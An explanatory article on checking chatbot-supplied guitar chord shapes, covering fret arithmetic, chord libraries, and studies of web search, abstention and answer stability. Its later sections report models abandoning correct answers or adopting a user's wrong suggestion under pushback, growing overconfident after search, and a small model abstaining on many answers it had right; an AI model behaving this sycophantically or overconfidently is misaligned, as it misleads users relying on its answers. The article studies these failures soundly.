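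A low hallucination rate may also offer less protection against errors in chords than in dates. When a fact is missing from a model's training data, the model may produce some internal signal that the fact is unfamiliar, which can lead it to decline to answer. When a model miscounts the frets on the B string, there may be no such signal, because the chord, the tuning and the counting procedure are all familiar.

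## What makes an exact answer more reliable?

A chatbot gives exact details more reliably when it doesn't have to depend on memory alone. A chord dictionary can supply a shape the model can't recall, and a short program can catch a miscounted fret. Web search often corrects wrong answers to short factual questions, but it also introduces some errors. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure helps much less, because some models change correct answers as soon as a user doubts them.

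### Taking the shapes from a list

In 2024, a web developer used ChatGPT to help build an interactive chord chart. ChatGPT wrote usable starting code but was so bad at positions and fingerings that the developer took those from a dictionary another programmer had published. The dictionary lists the frets and fingers for common chords in standard tuning, and the finished chart calculates the notes from those shapes.

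ChatGPT also made mistakes in the code, but they were easier to see than a wrong fret number in a chord shape. For example, its first fretboard had six frets when the developer needed 21.

A chord dictionary helps when the model never stored a shape or can't recall it. It does not help a player with an unusual tuning, and the shape it gives may not suit the song. D'Hooge and colleagues point out that learning tools usually pick their diagrams from a database of common positions, which are rarely the ones performers use.

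### Checking the frets with a program

Many chatbots can write and run short programs. A program can check a chord shape in five steps:

1. Number the twelve notes from C = 0 to B = 11. In standard tuning, the open strings are then 4, 9, 2, 7, 11 and 4, from lowest to highest.
2. Skip any string marked x, and add each remaining fret number to the number of its open string.
3. Subtract 12 from any total of 12 or more until it is below 12, because notes an octave apart have the same name.
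4. Compare the results with the chord's spelling. Every note of the chord should appear, and no others.
5. Leave out the open strings and subtract the lowest fret from the highest. A difference of more than about four is out of reach for most hands.

Suppose a chatbot gives 2x222x for F♯m7♭5, which is spelled F♯, A, C, E, or 6, 9, 0, 4.

| String | Open string | Fret | Total | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
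| 6th (lowest) | 4 | 2 | 6 | F♯ |
| 5th | 9 | x | | none |
| 4th | 2 | 2 | 4 | E |
| 3rd | 7 | 2 | 9 | A |
| 2nd | 11 | 2 | 13, which becomes 1 | C♯ |
| 1st (highest) | 4 | x | | none |

The shape contains a 1 (C♯), which doesn't belong in the chord, and has no 0 (C). Moving the finger on the second string down to the first fret fixes both faults. For a guitar tuned to D, A, D, G, A, D, only the open-string numbers change, to 2, 9, 2, 7, 9 and 2.

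The fifth step catches shapes that have the right notes but are unplayable. In the forum post *TGuitar*, a user complains that a guitar program plays D major with the same D on the three lowest strings. In standard tuning, that shape would be 10-5-0-2-3-2. All its notes belong to D major, but the player would have to press the second and tenth frets at once.

A program can also find shapes by trying every combination of frets and keeping those that pass. LilyPond, a free program for printing sheet music, can work out a diagram from a chord's notes. According to *Automatic fret diagrams* in its manual, the calculation doesn't work properly if the strings don't run in order from low to high, as on many ukuleles.

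### What the program cannot judge

The arithmetic is reliable only if the spelling and tuning it uses are correct. If a model confuses F♯m7♭5 with F♯m7, it may give the program the notes F♯, A, C♯ and E, and the program will then accept 2x222x. The spelling should therefore come from a source other than the model. The program also gives C♯ and D♭ the same number, so it can't check whether a chord has the right letter names.

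Some chords have exactly the same notes. Heckman (2019), a LilyPond user, pointed out on the developers' mailing list that this is true of C, E and G♯ augmented, so the correct root is vital. A program can require the root to be the lowest note, but guitarists disagree about whether it has to be. A classical guitarist on the same list thought any note of the chord could be the lowest. Kastrup (2019), a LilyPond developer, replied that a C chord with the low E string ringing sounds awful.

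The reach test is also crude. It passes 232212, the nearly impossible version of F♯m7♭5, because its frets are close together. A program also can't determine which notes a band played. It could confirm that every note of an invented riff for "Blackened" fits the key, even though the riff is wrong.

### How much web search helps

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) measured what happens when models can search the web. The latest results are from August 2026. One set of 783 questions covered fixed facts from before May 2024, which the models could in principle answer from memory. Another 288 covered things that had changed since the models were trained, such as who holds a certain post. The models chose whether to search, up to twice per question.

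| Model | Fixed facts, no search | Fixed facts, search available | Recent facts, search available | Recent facts, scripted Google search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |

On fixed facts, search removed more than half of GPT-5's wrong answers. It helped the two smaller models even more, and GPT-5-mini with search beat GPT-5 without it.

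For the last column, a script always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results. This raised scores on recent facts by 19 to 25 percentage points over the models' own searches, which suggests that a chord app should always fetch the chart itself instead of letting the model decide whether to. The two methods used different search systems, so the gap doesn't show that the models search badly.

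Kale's figures aren't entirely consistent. One table lists 418 fixed facts that GPT-5 chose to look up and got wrong without search, but its score of 75.5% on 783 questions means only about 192 wrong answers. The counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 do match its scores. Of the 681 fixed facts it looked up, search corrected 295 wrong answers, made 33 correct answers wrong, and left 143 wrong.

Two annotators sorted the failures in which a model had searched but still answered wrongly. On fixed facts, half or more of these failures came from a bad search query, which left out an important detail or was about something else. Poor or outdated sources accounted for 23% to 40%. In the remaining 11% to 17%, the model found the right information but did not use it correctly. On recent facts, poor sources were about as common as bad queries. The models also failed to search for 6% to 12.5% of the questions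 about recent facts, and got all of those wrong.

Each of these failures could happen with a chord. A model looking for F♯m7♭5 might search for "F♯m7 guitar chord" and copy a correct diagram of the wrong chord. It might copy a faulty tab, or find the right chart and still print the shape it learned in training.

Search also made the models overconfident. The typical gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy grew from 8 to 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 10 to 17 for GPT-5. A chatbot that has looked something up may sound surer than it should.

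Retrieved text corrects far more errors when it contains the right answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) gave small open models one retrieved sentence after they had answered a trivia question wrongly twice. Sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of these errors. Sentences without it corrected at most 12% by the main scoring method, and could also turn as many as 70% of a model's correct answers into wrong ones.

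Other studies found smaller benefits from search, or none. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), search results helped five Qwen3 models find and correct false statements, but the stronger models gained little. *WildSEEK* (2026) reports that search did not meaningfully improve the factuality of GPT, Gemini and Claude models on information-seeking requests. In a small experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), four models made numerical estimates about subjects such as health and personality, and search made the estimates worse overall. Claude Sonnet's median error rose by 140%.

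The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement. Kale chose facts that one or two searches should turn up, whereas an estimate may not appear on any page. A common chord shape is more like Kale's facts, so search should help with it, but a tab for an obscure song may not exist.

These results all concern search. No published study seems to measure how many wrong chord shapes a chatbot avoids by running a program. The program should do the addition correctly, so any remaining mistakes would come from the wrong chord spelling, the wrong tuning or the model not using the program's result.

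### Errors in chord libraries and tabs

LilyPond also comes with a file of ready-made guitar diagrams, and some of them have been wrong. In a July 2019 comment on a LilyPond bug report, *Appendix 4, Predefined fretboard diagram* (2013), Heckman said that the diagram for F augmented showed G augmented. The two chords (F, A, C♯ and G, B, D♯) have no notes in common, so the five-step check would have caught the error.

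Kastrup agreed that this diagram was clearly wrong. Sorensen (2019) had put the diagrams into LilyPond, copying them from a printed chord book. He didn't have enough experience to vouch for them, and offered to replace any that an expert reported as wrong. It isn't clear whether the mistake was in the book or was made in copying. An earlier error was certainly a mistake in the file. Percival (2011) logged a report that a missing semicolon had produced wrong diagrams for D♯ and E♭ augmented.

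Heckman's comment contained a mistake too. Heckman read the finger numbers under four of the diagrams as fret numbers and objected to them. A chatbot that reads a chord chart could easily do the same. For example, the eighth-fret C major chord has the fingering 1-3-4-2-1-1. Read as frets, those numbers differ by only one fret on one string from 133211, a standard shape for F major.

Sources can also disagree about what a chord's name means. deruyter (2011) noticed that LilyPond's manual printed C♯ diminished as three notes, C♯, E and G, next to a diagram that didn't match. According to a message quoted in deruyter's later reply, a chord book listed the chord in the diagram as C♯dim7, which has a fourth note, and used "dim" and "dim7" as names for the same chord. Many theory books treat them as different chords. Anyone writing a program to check a "dim" chord has to know which convention applies.

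An undated list of chord spellings by Voith, on a tab site, uses the symbol A7(5b) for two chords. The symbol is correct for A, C♯, E♭, G, but the other chord, A, C, E♭, G, should be labelled Am7♭5. The notes are right in both cases, yet anyone who looks up A7(5b) finds two different sets of notes.

Tabs are less reliable than chord lists. The web already held more than 4.5 million tabs and chord sequences when *Guitar Tab Mining, Analysis and Ranking* (Macrae and Dixon, 2011) described them as typically error-prone and incomplete. Ratings are an imperfect guide because, as *Visual Guitar Tab Comparison* (Heyen, Diaz Mendoza and colleagues, 2023) notes, the most correct version of a song may have arrived late and collected fewer ratings than a worse one. *Online Tablature* (Hershoff, Mulready and colleagues, 2020), a student project, observes that beginners often can't spot the errors. A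 chatbot that copies the top-rated tab also copies its mistakes.

### What abstention costs

A model that can neither look up a fact nor work it out can still avoid a false answer by abstaining, but it will usually withhold some correct answers too. Even the consistency check that removed two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers also removed some right ones.

A small model can lose many more right answers by abstaining. Tran gave Qwen2.5 7B the option to abstain and looked at questions where asking again had not changed whether the answer was right. The model abstained on 94% of those it had got wrong, but also on 62% of those it had got right. At these rates, a model that would otherwise get 60 of 100 questions right would give about 23 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and leave 75 unanswered.

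Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that search generally improved models' accuracy on answerable questions but made them worse at declining to answer unanswerable ones. A guitarist who asks for the tab of a song nobody has transcribed may therefore get a confident answer based on pages about other songs.

Developers seem to strike this balance differently. On the search questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), where every model uses the same search engine, Claude models appeared to favour accuracy in the answers they gave over the number of questions they answered. That is usually the better choice for common chords, because the player can easily look up the shape elsewhere.

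### Asking "are you sure?"

In *Certainty robustness* (February 2026), Saadat and Nemzer gave four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning. After each answer, they replied "Are you sure?" or, in a separate run, "You are wrong!", whether or not the answer was correct.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after "Are you sure?" | Correct after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
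| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 corrected 6 wrong answers but abandoned 72 right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 coped with that question but abandoned 93 right answers when told it was wrong. Newer models may behave differently, but a user can't tell from the reply alone whether the model has corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer.

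If a model keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?", that is also little reason to trust the answer more. Gemini 3 Pro was the steadiest of the four models, and 84.5% of its first answers were right. After the question, 167 answers were still right and 24 were still wrong, so 87% of these 191 were right, hardly more than before.

Repeating the question is also unlikely to expose a stable error. Tran retested 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered wrongly twice. Asking up to three more times corrected two answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases. But the models Tran tested also gave up many correct answers when the user suggested a plausible wrong one, so a chatbot may agree with a guitarist who asks "Isn't it 2x222x?" even if that shape is wrong.

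Challenging an answer can help if it makes the model redo the work. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this with problems that required tracking two counters through a series of steps. When the user simply asked for the answer again, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculation in 15% of replies. Under most kinds of polite disagreement, it did so in 70% to 91% of replies, and 85% to 94% of those ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing any calculation, and when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Neither model used thinking in these tests. A user can instead ask for the calculation directly, which requests the same work without pressing the model to change its answer.

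### What a player can do

A better follow-up than "are you sure?" is "Which note does each string sound?" For 2x221x, the answer should be F♯, silent, E, A, C, silent. The player can compare these notes with the chord's spelling in a theory book or chord dictionary. Some dictionaries give the note on each string as well as the frets, as Tabs4Acoustic's *CMaj guitar chord* does for x32010.

The chatbot's list of notes can be wrong too. A model that prints 2x222x may list the second string's note as C because the chord requires C. The player should therefore count up the frets on at least the string that matters most, here the one with the flattened fifth. That string is B when open, C at the first fret and C♯ at the second, so the listed C is wrong.

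If the guitar isn't in standard tuning, the question should name all six open strings. A riff has no chord spelling to compare with, so the player needs the recording or a trustworthy transcription.

Playing the chord next shows at once whether a hand can reach it, and a clash with the recording often reveals a wrong note. But players can miss a wrong chord that sounds good by itself. A beginner who plays x32000 for C major will hear a pleasant C major seventh, so it helps to count the frets first.
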